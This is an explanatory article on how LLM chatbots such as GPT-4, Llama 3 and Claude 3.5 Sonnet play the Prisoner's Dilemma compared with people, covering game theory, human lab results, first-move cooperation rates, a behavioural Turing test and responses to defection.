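# How LLM Chatbots Play the Prisoner's Dilemma Compared with People

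## What is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and how do people play it?

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Defecting always earns the individual more, but two players who both cooperate do better than two who both defect. Researchers in economics, psychology and biology have used the game for more than half a century as the simplest model of a clash between private and common interest, and thousands of people have played it for money in laboratories. Since 2023, researchers have also given it to chatbots that run on large language models, which are programs trained first to predict text and then to act as assistants. Most of the models tested in 2023 and 2024 opened with cooperation much more often than people do. How unusual that is depends on the human cooperation rate used for comparison, which varies a great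 deal with the version of the game and how long people have been playing it.

### The payoffs

Four payoffs define the game. A player who defects while the partner cooperates gets T, the temptation. Two cooperators get R each, the reward, and two defectors get P each, the punishment. A player who cooperates while the partner defects gets S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if T > R > P > S. Experimenters usually add the condition 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

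Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, a laboratory experiment that pairs people with a chatbot, use T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | player 30, partner 30 | player 0, partner 37 |
| **Player defects** | player 37, partner 0 | player 17, partner 17 |

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 37 points instead of 30, and if the partner defects, it earns 17 instead of 0. Defecting earns more whatever the partner does, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. But two players who both reason this way get 17 points each, when they would have gotten 30 each if both had cooperated.

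The argument assumes that a player cares only about her own points. Someone who also values her partner's earnings, or who dislikes exploiting people, may have good reason to cooperate under the same payoff table.

### When the players meet again

In a one-shot game the players meet once, and the dominance argument applies as it stands. In a finitely repeated game they play a number of rounds that both know in advance. In an indefinitely repeated game, another round follows each round with a fixed continuation probability, δ (delta). Economists call one such match a supergame, and often call the game "infinitely repeated" after the theory they use to analyse it. With δ = 0.8 a supergame lasts five rounds on average, but the players never know whether the current round is the last.

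If self-interested players know which round is last, backward induction leads them to defect in every round. In round ten of a ten-round game, there are no later rounds to consider, so each player treats it as a one-shot game and defects. Both can foresee this in round nine, and nothing they do then will change round ten, so they defect in round nine as well. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to the first round.

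Without a known last round the argument has nowhere to start, and the threat of losing future cooperation can hold a partner in line. The harshest such threat is grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect for the rest of the match. Against a partner who plays grim trigger, a player who keeps cooperating expects R in every round, a total of R/(1 − δ). A player who defects at once gets T, and after that P in every round that follows, a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

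R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, the threshold is 7/20, or 0.35. At δ = 0.8, steady cooperation earns an expected 150 points, while immediate defection earns 105. When δ is above the threshold, two players using grim trigger are in equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

Two players who both always defect are in equilibrium too, however, at any value of δ. A player who hopes for cooperation has to worry about meeting one of them and collecting S in the first round, and S does not appear in the formula at all. Risk dominance brings that worry in. Suppose the player thinks the partner equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect. Cooperation is risk dominant if grim trigger is the better reply to that coin flip. Adding up the expected totals against both kinds of partner gives

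δ ≥ (T + P − S − R)/(T − S),

here 24/37, or about 0.65. (Anwar and Georgalos arrive at the same fraction by another route, as the threshold for a family of more forgiving strategies.)

With these payoffs, cooperation at δ = 0.5 is an equilibrium but not risk dominant. Cooperating is the better choice only if a player believes there is at least a 74% chance that the partner will play grim trigger. At δ = 0.8, where cooperation is also risk dominant, a 27% chance is enough.

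Below the equilibrium threshold, cooperation should die out among self-interested players once they understand the game. Above it, both cooperation and defection are consistent with the theory. The risk-dominance threshold is an attempt to predict which one players will settle on. Under this prediction, cooperation should take hold only where it is worthwhile even for a player who seriously doubts that the partner will cooperate.

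### How often people cooperate

In one-shot games, people cooperate far more often than they would if they followed the dominance argument. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran three experiments with 1,993 participants. In the largest, 1,609 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, each played a single game for money, with one of eight payoff tables. Between 47% and 64% cooperated, depending on the table. Students at Nottingham who played all eight tables, without learning any results in between, cooperated at rates from 28% to 49%; for online workers who did the same, the rates ranged from 40% to 60%. A quarter of the students defected in all eight games, 8% cooperated in all eight, and the rest cooperated in some and defected in others. As a rough summary, about half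 of people new to the game cooperate, though the rate varies widely between groups.

It is less clear which features of the payoff table matter. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, pooled 96 Prisoner's Dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants. Her index of risk, (P − S)/P, best explained why cooperation differed between one-shot games, and her index of temptation, (T − R)/T, did so in finitely repeated ones. Gächter and colleagues reanalysed the 73 games in her data that people had played either once or with changing partners. Only 36 of those games meet both of the payoff conditions given above, and in those 36 the estimated effect of risk shrinks from −0.26 to −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Some of this may be because dropping half the games reduces statistical power. In their own experiments, the effect that held up throughout was that of the gain from mutual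 cooperation over mutual defection, (R − P)/R. Whichever features matter, we can learn little from comparing a chatbot's cooperation rate with a human rate from a different payoff table.

*The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) reports the central experiment on indefinitely repeated games. In it, 266 New York University undergraduates played between 23 and 77 supergames each and were randomly re-paired for every supergame. T, P and S stayed at 50, 25 and 12 points, while R and δ varied between groups. The last two columns give the percentage of students who cooperated in the first round of a supergame.

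| δ | R | Equilibrium threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | First supergame | All supergames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 34% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 54% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 57% | 39% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 34% | 26% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 37% | 61% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 57% | 85% |

In their first supergame, the students responded only weakly to the incentives. A higher chance of meeting again had no consistent effect, and when R = 40 the group with the higher chance cooperated less. Over the whole session, cooperation rates ranged from 10% to 85% across groups, roughly in the order expected from the thresholds. When cooperation could not be an equilibrium, first-round cooperation fell from 29% in supergames that began within the first ten rounds of play to 5.5% in those that began about a hundred rounds later. When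 cooperation was risk dominant, it rose from 47% to 71% over the same period. When cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, it fell from 31% to 22%.

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) later found the same pattern in pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. Where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, the share of subjects who cooperated in round one fell from 34% in the first supergame to 14% by the seventh. Where it could, the share was 51% in the first and 49% by the seventh. In games where cooperation was not risk dominant, the share fell from 36% in the first supergame to 20% by the fifteenth, while in games where it was, the share rose from 54% to 63%. Cooperation was therefore more common when either condition was met, but neither guaranteed it. Three groups in the pooled data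 played with δ = 0.875 and payoffs that made cooperation risk dominant, yet by the seventh supergame 86% of one group cooperated in round one, compared with only 30% and 35% of the other two.

Cooperation also falls with experience in one-shot games. When people played a series of these games, each with a new partner, between 5% and 42% cooperated in the seventh, across six payoff tables. This seems to be partly because people learn what to expect of others. In the pooled data, subjects were 12 percentage points more likely to open a match with cooperation if their partner in the previous match, usually a different person, had done so. People also cooperate more after a supergame that happened to run long.

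In a meta-study by Embrey and colleagues, cited in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, cooperation in finitely repeated games always dropped close to zero in the last round, much as backward induction predicts. Cooperation in the first round is often far higher, so people anticipate the end but do not follow the reasoning all the way back to the start. Cooperation does not collapse in a comparable way in games with a random end. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) compared finite and indefinite games of the same expected length, and people cooperated more in the indefinite ones.

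Much of the cooperation in repeated games looks calculated. In an experiment by Reuben and Suetens that the survey describes, players made one choice in case the current round was the last and another in case it was not. They cooperated more when the round was not the last, and few returned a partner's cooperation when they knew it was. Dreber and colleagues found that people who give away more in a dictator game, where one player decides how to divide a sum of money, also cooperate more in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only where cooperation cannot be an equilibrium. When the researchers asked their subjects about their motives, most named earning the most points in the long run.

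### Which strategies people use

A cooperation rate does not reveal how players respond to each other. For that, researchers describe play with a handful of simple rules:

- **Always defect** and **always cooperate** ignore the other player.
- **Tit-for-tat:** cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move. Suspicious tit-for-tat differs only in that it opens with defection.
- **Grim trigger:** cooperate until the first defection by the other player, then defect for good.
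- **Win-stay lose-shift:** repeat the last move if it earned T or R, otherwise switch.

Strategy frequency estimation, which Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced in 2011, infers players' strategies from their moves, since strategies can't be observed directly. The researcher first lists candidate strategies. For each player and each candidate, a program works out which move the strategy would have prescribed in each round, given the play so far, and counts how often the player's move matches. Because players make mistakes, the method assumes that someone following a strategy departs from it in any round with a small probability γ. The probability of a player's moves under a given strategy is then the product of one factor of (1 − γ) for each match and one factor of γ for each mismatch.

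Take a five-round match in which the partner plays C, D, C, C, C and the player answers with C, C, D, C, C. With slips in one round out of ten the candidates compare as follows:

| Strategy | Prescribed moves | Matches | Probability of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C C D C C | 5 of 5 | 0.59 |
| Always cooperate | C C C C C | 4 of 5 | 0.066 |
| Grim trigger | C C D D D | 3 of 5 | 0.007 |
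| Always defect | D D D D D | 1 of 5 | 0.0001 |

Last, the program searches for the mix of strategies across the group, and the rate of slips, that make the records of all players combined most probable. The result is each strategy's share of the group, such as 60% always defect and 30% tit-for-tat. The method does not need to assign any single player to a strategy.

In the 2011 experiment, always defect accounted for 92% of play under the conditions least favourable to cooperation (δ = 0.5, R = 32). It accounted for none under the most favourable conditions (δ = 0.75, R = 48), where tit-for-tat had the largest share at 56%. The survey gathers estimates from several papers for 17 sets of conditions. Always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together account for most play in 15 of the 17 sets, and for at least 70% in 11. Win-stay lose-shift does well in computer simulations but never has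 a sizeable share among people. Always cooperate is also rare, mostly between 0% and 8%, although it reached 24% in one experiment.

These shares deserve some caution. If the partner never defects, always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all produce unbroken cooperation, so the moves don't show which strategy a player is using. This is a nuisance with human data but a serious problem when two chatbots that cooperate nearly all the time play each other. The estimates also depend on which strategies are on the list of candidates. With six on the list, the 2011 paper estimated that 30% of the students with δ = 0.75 and R = 40 used always cooperate. A later re-estimate from the same data, with eleven on the list, put that share at zero. Still, the method recovered the right answer from simulated data, and its estimates broadly agreed with the strategies people chose when Dal Bó and Fréchette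 asked them to specify one directly. The broad division between players who always defect and players who cooperate conditionally is solid, but the finer split between tit-for-tat and grim trigger is less certain.

### What it means for a chatbot to play

A chatbot plays by continuing a text. The researcher writes a prompt containing the rules, the payoffs and a request for a choice. The model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the two steps repeat until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely pieces. A program then classifies the answer as cooperate or defect. In a repeated game, the program adds each round's result to the prompt before requesting the next choice, and the model has no other record of the match.

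In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had three models play the game: Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The prompt gave the rules, told the model to "get the highest possible number of points in the long run", and listed the recent moves. Each game ran for 100 rounds at a temperature of 0.7, and the researchers repeated every game 100 times. They also checked whether the models understood the prompt by asking them for the payoffs, past moves and running totals. The models answered most of these questions correctly 80% to 100% of the time, but only after the researchers included the totals in the prompt. Llama 2 had done badly when it had to add them up itself. Without such a check, it is hard to know whether a model made odd moves because of its disposition or because it misread the payoffs.

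Studies of chatbots use repeated sessions in place of human subjects. A hundred sessions with one model all sample the same source, while a hundred students each bring their own habits and beliefs. This difference alone explains some of the narrow spread in chatbot results. A cooperation rate of 90% across the sessions estimates the probability that the model will answer "cooperate" when given that prompt.

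A new chatbot session also starts with no memory of earlier games. In the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, people played seven supergames in a row against GPT-5.2, and the software reset the chatbot before each one without telling it how many there were. The researchers also fixed the exact version of the model, because a provider can change the model behind a product name from one month to the next. The closest human counterpart to a chatbot in a new session is a person in her first supergame, before experience has made her more or less cooperative. The match is imperfect because the Prisoner's Dilemma very probably appears many times in the model's training text.

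Anwar and Georgalos paid their human participants a £5 fee plus 8 pence per point for one supergame drawn at random, so defecting on a cooperator in a round that counted earned 56 pence more than cooperating. The chatbot earned nothing. Points affect a model's choice only through the text of the prompt, so a researcher who wants the model to aim for points has to write that into the instructions.

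## How often do chatbots cooperate on the first move, compared with people?

The leading chatbots of 2023 and 2024 all cooperated on the first move more often than people did, by 15 to 55 percentage points. The best-known measurement is from *A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. In a five-round Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 opened by cooperating in 91.7% of sessions and GPT-3.5 in 76.7%, compared with 45.1% among people.

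### The experiment

The researchers gave OpenAI's models a personality questionnaire and six games from behavioural economics, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. They used snapshots, or frozen copies, of GPT-4 from 14 March 2023 and GPT-3.5 from 1 March 2023 (the paper calls GPT-3.5 "ChatGPT-3"). They also tried the chatbots on OpenAI's website, where the free version behaved much like the GPT-3.5 snapshot and the paid version much like GPT-4.

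Each session started with no earlier conversation, a temperature of 1 and OpenAI's default system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant," which gave the model a general role but didn't mention games or points. The model read a description of the game and named its move. A program extracted the move from the answer, and a person checked the result. When an answer contained no valid move, the researchers asked again in a new session until they had enough valid answers.

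The researchers wanted 90 valid answers per model for this game. GPT-4's published cooperation rate of 91.7% doesn't fit that number, since it would mean 82.5 cooperative answers. The published rates for both models do fit 60 first moves each, with 55 cooperative for GPT-4 and 46 for GPT-3.5. The standard errors printed beside the payoffs also fit 60. Perhaps the 90 includes answers from later rounds. Even with 60 sessions, the gap between either model and the human rate is far too large to be due to chance.

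The human data came from MobLab, a platform teachers use to run economics games with their classes. Across all the games, the data cover 88,595 people in 59 countries between 2015 and 2023, mostly college and high-school students. Most people contributed a single observation to a game. The sample is very large for the field, but it comes from students in lessons, and Mei and colleagues say the comparison needs a broader population.

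The researchers describe the instructions as the same for chatbots and people. The rules were the same, but some of the wording may have differed, because two experts prepared the chat prompts. The paper's example prompt, for the dictator game, begins "Hi, let's play a game." The money in the chatbots' games was fictitious, so the researchers were in effect asking the models how they would play.

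### What the opening move was worth

Mei and colleagues calculated what each player's first move would earn on average against a random person from the MobLab data. They combined the moves they had already collected with the human cooperation rates, so no chatbot played against a live person.

| First player | Own payoff | Partner's payoff | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $205 | $531 | $737 |
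| GPT-3.5 | $250 | $471 | $722 |
| A person | $345 | $345 | $690 |

GPT-4 earned 40% less than a person would in the same position, while its partner earned 54% more than a person's partner would. Their combined earnings were 7% higher.

It is easier to see why with the individual payoffs. The averages fit a game with T = $700, R = $400, P = $300 and S = $0. In such a game, cooperating costs a player exactly $300 whatever the partner does: $400 instead of $700 if the partner cooperates, and nothing instead of $300 if the partner defects. It also raises the partner's payoff by exactly $400. A player who cooperates with probability c, against a partner who cooperates with probability p, can therefore expect

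300 − 300c + 400p dollars.

GPT-4 cooperates 91.7% of the time and a random person 45.1%, so GPT-4 would earn an average of $205 against a random person (300 − 275 + 180). A player who always defected would average $480 against the same people. Each act of cooperation costs the player $300 and raises the pair's total by only $100.

The students' 45% cooperation rate comes from a game that gives people comparatively little reason to cooperate. Its (R − P)/R ratio is only 0.25, compared with 0.43 in the game that Anwar and Georgalos used, and people in the experiments by Gächter and colleagues cooperated more when this ratio was higher. This matters for the size of the gap between the students and GPT-4, which cooperated in 92% of sessions with the same payoffs.

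A cooperative player's payoff still depends on the other player. By the same formula, when two copies of GPT-4 play each other, each has an expected payoff of $392, which is $47 more than when two people play each other. Each copy loses an average of $275 by cooperating but gains an average of $367 from the other's cooperation.

The payoffs also cover only the first of five rounds. A player may sensibly give up $300 in round one if that brings cooperation in rounds two to four, and GPT-4 did switch to defection as soon as a partner had defected. GPT-4 was generous at the start, but we can't tell from the table whether it would have earned less than a typical student over the whole match.

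### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether an interrogator could tell it from a person. Mei and colleagues replaced the interrogator with a calculation. A program draws one move at random from the chatbot's sessions and one from the human data, and checks which is more common among people. If the chatbot's move is more common, it looks more typically human, so the chatbot wins that draw. Identical moves count as a tie. The researchers ran 10,000 draws for each comparison.

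With only two possible moves, one can work out the result by hand. Defection is the more common human move, at 54.9%. The chatbot therefore wins only when it defects and the person cooperates, and loses only when it cooperates and the person defects. For GPT-4:

- it loses in 0.917 × 0.549 = 50.3% of draws;
- it wins in 0.083 × 0.451 = 3.8% of draws;
- the remaining 45.9% are ties.

The simulated draws gave the same figures. The table also shows the figures for GPT-3.5 and for a second person in the chatbot's place. The last row is for a program that always defects. This program was not part of the experiment, but its figures come from the same arithmetic.

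| Player tested against a random person | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.8% | 45.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.5% | 47.4% | 42.1% |
| Another person | 24.8% | 50.5% | 24.8% |
| A program that always defects | 45.1% | 54.9% | 0% |

A program that always defects never loses on this test, so it seems more human than an actual human, although no population of students behaves that way. A player's wins minus its losses equal p − c, where p is the human cooperation rate and c is the player's own. Every additional defection therefore improves the score, and a player that matched the human rate exactly would only break even. The test measures how close a player is to the most common human move rather than to the mix of moves people make.

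Mei and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, noting that a machine that always made the most common human move could only win or tie. They also describe a stricter interrogator who knows how both the chatbot and people tend to play. Against the program that always defects, this interrogator would identify the human whenever the human cooperated, which happens in 45.1% of draws, and would have to guess in the rest.

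In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 was far from both the human mix of moves and the most common human move. The paper's abstract calls GPT-4 "statistically indistinguishable from a random human", and it passed the test when results were averaged over all the games, while GPT-3.5 failed. GPT-4 did clearly worse than a person would in only two places, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the role of investor in a trust game, where a player decides how much money to hand to a partner who may keep it.

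### Other models

In *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024), largely the same team later gave the games to chatbots from five companies. They reused the earlier prompts and human data and collected 50 valid answers per game from each model, using the versions available at the end of July 2024. Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2 cooperated on the first move every time. GPT-4o did so in 94% of sessions and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 60%.

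The table combines the two experiments. Its last column gives a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of underlying rates compatible with so few sessions.

| Player | Sessions | Cooperated on first move | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Mistral Large 2 (Mistral) | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
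| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 50 | 94% | 84–98% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 (OpenAI) | 60 | 91.7% | 82–96% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 (OpenAI) | 60 | 76.7% | 65–86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 50 | 60% | 46–72% |
| People (MobLab) | | 45.1% | |

Xie and colleagues call Gemini 1.5 Pro's cooperation rate significantly higher than the human one. The difference only just meets the usual standard for significance, and would have missed it if two or three of the model's 50 sessions had gone the other way. For the other models in the table, a few sessions either way would not change whether the difference is significant.

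In the Turing test, Llama 3.1 405B had the highest average win rate of the five models across all the games, at 46.4%, compared with 39.5% for one person tested against another. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma it won no draws, because it never defected, and lost 54.9% of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro came closest to a human result in that game, winning 18.0% and losing 32.9%.

The two experiments share prompts, human data and several authors, so they can't count as independent confirmation of each other. If something in the wording nudged models towards cooperation, it did so in both. In *Playing games with GPT*, Brookins and DeBacker (2024) separately compared GPT-3.5, run in June 2023, with people in laboratory experiments. The model cooperated about 65% of the time and the people 37%. This 28-point gap is close to the 32 points that Mei and colleagues found for GPT-3.5, though both cooperation rates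 are lower than in that study. Brookins and DeBacker accessed the model through its general name, under which OpenAI kept issuing updates, so they may or may not have used the March snapshot.

The University of Mannheim describes another experiment in which GPT played the dilemma with a human and estimated how likely the human was to cooperate. GPT cooperated more than humans did, and its estimates were more optimistic than theirs.

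The human rates in these comparisons also depend on the payoffs. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016), each person played one of four games once. The games differed only in how much the players earned if both cooperated, and cooperation rose from 23% to 60% as that payoff increased.

The higher chatbot rates exceed almost any human benchmark. The highest human rates were 64% in the large online experiment by Gächter and colleagues and 57% in the first supergames of Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment. GPT-4, GPT-4o and the three models that always cooperated even exceeded the 85% that one group of students in the 2011 experiment reached over a whole session, although the models had no practice and played only five rounds.

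The 60% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and the 65% for GPT-3.5, however, are near the top of what people do in one-shot games, and some groups of people would match them. These two results seem to show only that chatbots cooperated more than the particular people they were compared with, while the others seem to show chatbots cooperating more than inexperienced people in general.

The figures above describe chatbots as they were between March 2023 and July 2024, and would be a poor guide to how a current model opens. No first-move rates appear to have been published for models released in 2025 or 2026 under instructions comparable to those of Mei and colleagues. Anwar and Georgalos tested a later model, GPT-5.2, but their game had a random end, different payoffs and live human partners, so its rate isn't directly comparable with those in the table.

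### Why chatbot results look so narrow

Chatbots also varied less than people. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is almost inevitable given their high cooperation rates, because a player that cooperates nine times in ten has little room to vary. But chatbots varied less in the other games too. In the dictator game, GPT-4 offered exactly half of the money in every session. Many people offered nothing, which neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 ever did. Xie and colleagues found that the choices of all five leading models they tested also clustered tightly, usually around one or two of the several choices that are popular with people.

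The data don't support the conclusion that chatbots are more consistent than people, because the human moves come from many people and the chatbot's all come from one model.

Two hypothetical classes of 100 students could cooperate at about the same rate for different reasons. In the first, 45 students always cooperate and 55 always defect. In the second, each student independently has a 45% chance of cooperating. If every student plays once, both classes produce about 45 cooperative moves and 55 defections, but each student's move is perfectly predictable only in the first class.

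Real people fall somewhere in between. In a study by Gächter and colleagues, students in Nottingham played the game with eight different payoff tables, and a third of them made the same choice all eight times, so some of the variation comes from lasting differences between people. The MobLab data can't be used to measure how much, because most people in it were observed only once.

Sixty sessions with GPT-4 are like one student playing sixty times. The model defected in five of them. If each MobLab student always repeated their own choice, GPT-4 would be less consistent than any of them, even though its results as a whole vary much less than theirs. Mei and colleagues likewise say that the difference between the two distributions is not informative in itself, and that one person asked repeatedly might vary about as much as a chatbot.

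The temperature setting also affects how much a chatbot's first move varies between sessions. Near zero, the software nearly always picks the most likely word, so almost every session would produce the same move. An experimenter can therefore reduce a chatbot's variation by changing one number, but can't easily reduce the variation among students.

It would be fairer to compare a group of people with a group of different models. All five models from 2024 leaned towards cooperation, while five random students from the MobLab data would all open with cooperation only about 2% of the time. But the models are hardly independent, so five people from one family might be a better comparison than five strangers. The models' makers train them in similar ways, on overlapping text and for the same kind of work.

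Xie and colleagues also used the Wasserstein distance to try to measure how far each model was from the whole human distribution, which the Turing test does not measure. If each distribution is a heap of sand spread over the possible moves, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, counting both how much sand has to move and how far. In a game with two moves, this is the difference between the cooperation rates. On the first move of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a model that always cooperates is 55 percentage points from people, Gemini 1.5 Pro is 15 points away, and the program that always defects, which got a perfect score on the Turing test, is 45 points away.

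Across the games, the five leading models were between 20.5 and 24.0 units from people. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2 were only 4.5 units from each other, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was about as far from the other chatbots as from people. The researchers tried 17 models, including older and smaller ones, and a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was the closest to people, at 17.2 units. They attributed this to its more varied answers. Later versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave a narrower range of answers in several games, so the updates over that period, if anything, moved these models further from human variety.

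A chatbot's narrow range of behavior matters in practice, even if it isn't evidence of character, because one model can play a very large number of games at once. When two students are paired at random, both cooperate on the first move about 20% of the time, and both defect about 30% of the time. For two separate sessions of GPT-4, the figures are 84% and less than 1%. Mei and colleagues think this consistency is useful because it makes a model easier to predict. They also worry about replacing the variety of a human population with one set of habits, especially for important decisions in new settings.

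## What do chatbots do after the other player defects?

Chatbots usually answer a defection with a defection. What they do next depends on the model and the experiment. GPT-4 went back to cooperating almost at once in one experiment and never did in another. Some models look more forgiving than people and others less, but most of the human evidence comes from different games.

### Four properties of a strategy

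A player who cooperates in half the rounds may be copying an erratic partner, or may have cooperated until the partner's first defection and then stopped. Fontana and colleagues separate such players by scoring five properties. One is simply how often a player copies the partner's last move. The other four, in slightly simplified form, are:

- A player is nice if it never defects before its partner does.
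- A player is retaliatory if it defects right after the partner has defected.
- A player is forgiving if it cooperates again after the partner has defected.
- A player is troublemaking if it defects when the partner has just cooperated.

Here is how tit-for-tat and grim trigger respond to the same six moves by a partner:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | C | D | C | C | D | C |
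| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D | D |

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are both "nice", meaning they don't defect first. Here the partner defects first, in round 2. Both strategies retaliate in rounds 3 and 6. Tit-for-tat forgives in round 4, after the partner cooperates again, but grim trigger never does.

The fourth property, troublemaking, means defecting right after the partner cooperates. Tit-for-tat never does this, but grim trigger does in rounds 4 and 5. It therefore counts as troublemaking in two of the three rounds that follow cooperation by the partner, even though the partner defected first. A high troublemaking score can mean that a player defects unprovoked or that it is still punishing an earlier defection, and the niceness score helps distinguish the two.

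After a partner defects, a tit-for-tat player cooperates again only once the partner has. If two tit-for-tat players defect in the same round, they will defect for the rest of the match. To end this, one player has to cooperate while the other is still defecting, and GPT-4 often did this in the experiment by Mei and colleagues.

### GPT-4 retaliated and then returned

In the second round of the game used by Mei and colleagues, GPT-4 repeated its first move if the partner had cooperated. If the partner had defected, every GPT-4 session that had opened with cooperation switched to defection. Most cooperative GPT-3.5 sessions and most cooperative people also switched.

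The researchers also ran 30 full five-round matches with each model, in which the partner defected twice and then cooperated twice. The table shows how many times each model cooperated in each of the three rounds for which the paper gives counts, and what the two textbook strategies would have done.

| | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's moves so far | none | D, D | D, D, C, C |
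| GPT-4 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| GPT-3.5 | 21 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Tit-for-tat | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| Grim trigger | cooperates | defects | defects |

GPT-4 was more forgiving than tit-for-tat in round 3, cooperating in 25 of 30 sessions even though its partner had defected in both earlier rounds.

Mei and colleagues describe this as an attempt to win the partner back. The moves are consistent with that, but also with a simple tendency to punish for one round and then stop. Because the scripted partner began cooperating in round 3, the experiment doesn't show how long GPT-4 would have continued to cooperate if the partner had kept defecting.

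### Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 against random opponents

Five rounds give a model little time to work out what its partner is doing. The 100-round games that Fontana and colleagues ran with Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 better show how a model's play settles over time. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and the prompt included the number of rounds. In each round the opponent cooperated with a fixed probability, regardless of the model's moves. The researchers varied this probability from 0 to 1 between games.

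In these games, the textbook strategy tit-for-tat would cooperate almost exactly as often as its opponent. Grim trigger, another textbook strategy, would rarely cooperate unless the opponent almost never defected, because the first defection usually comes early. The table gives both strategies' cooperation rates over 100 rounds, along with the average points per round for a player who always cooperates and one who always defects.

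| Opponent's chance of cooperating | Tit-for-tat cooperates | Grim trigger cooperates | Points from always cooperating | Points from always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 41% | 2% | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 3% | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 10% | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3 | 5 |

Llama 3's results resemble those in the grim trigger column. It cooperated in less than 30% of rounds with every opponent that ever defected, and in nearly 100% with the one that never did.

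Llama 2 almost never cooperated when the opponent's chance of cooperating was 0.4 or lower. Above 0.4, its cooperation rose steeply, most sharply between 0.6 and 0.7. At 0.4, it defected much more often than tit-for-tat would have.

GPT-3.5 reacted least to its opponent's choices. It cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds when the opponent mostly defected. Its cooperation rate rose gradually as the opponent cooperated more, but didn't reach 100% even when the opponent always cooperated.

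Strategy frequency estimation gave similar results. Grim trigger fitted Llama 3 best against every opponent. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, the best fit changed from grim trigger to always cooperate once the opponent's chance of cooperating passed about 0.6. No other candidate strategy, including tit-for-tat, described any of the models well.

All three models were nice, meaning they rarely defected first. This is easy against hostile opponents, because an opponent that cooperates 20% of the time will defect in round one in four games out of five. The models often retaliated against hostile opponents and seldom forgave them, though GPT-3.5 was the mildest. When the opponent cooperated more than half the time, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 became more forgiving and less troublemaking. Llama 3 did not change until the opponent stopped defecting altogether. Because it was both nice and troublemaking, it seems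 to have been responding to earlier defections rather than defecting unprovoked.

No model was nice, retaliatory and forgiving all at once against any opponent. Tit-for-tat has all three properties, and Fontana and colleagues note that such strategies do best against a wide range of opponents.

Temperature made little difference. When the researchers repeated the games with Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 at temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0, the cooperation curves had almost the same shape, though GPT-3.5 switched more sharply between defection and cooperation at the lower settings.

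### Whether the models understood the history

The researchers asked the models comprehension questions after every round of three 100-round games against an opponent that moved at random. The models answered most of them correctly, so their moves probably did not come from misreading the payoff table.

A model that can answer questions about the game's history may still use it badly. Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2 play an opponent that always defected, and varied how many past rounds the prompt listed. In every version shown, Llama 2 was defecting consistently after about five to ten rounds. It continued to defect when the prompt listed only the last ten rounds, but when the prompt listed the full history, it soon began cooperating again and cooperated all the time after round 50.

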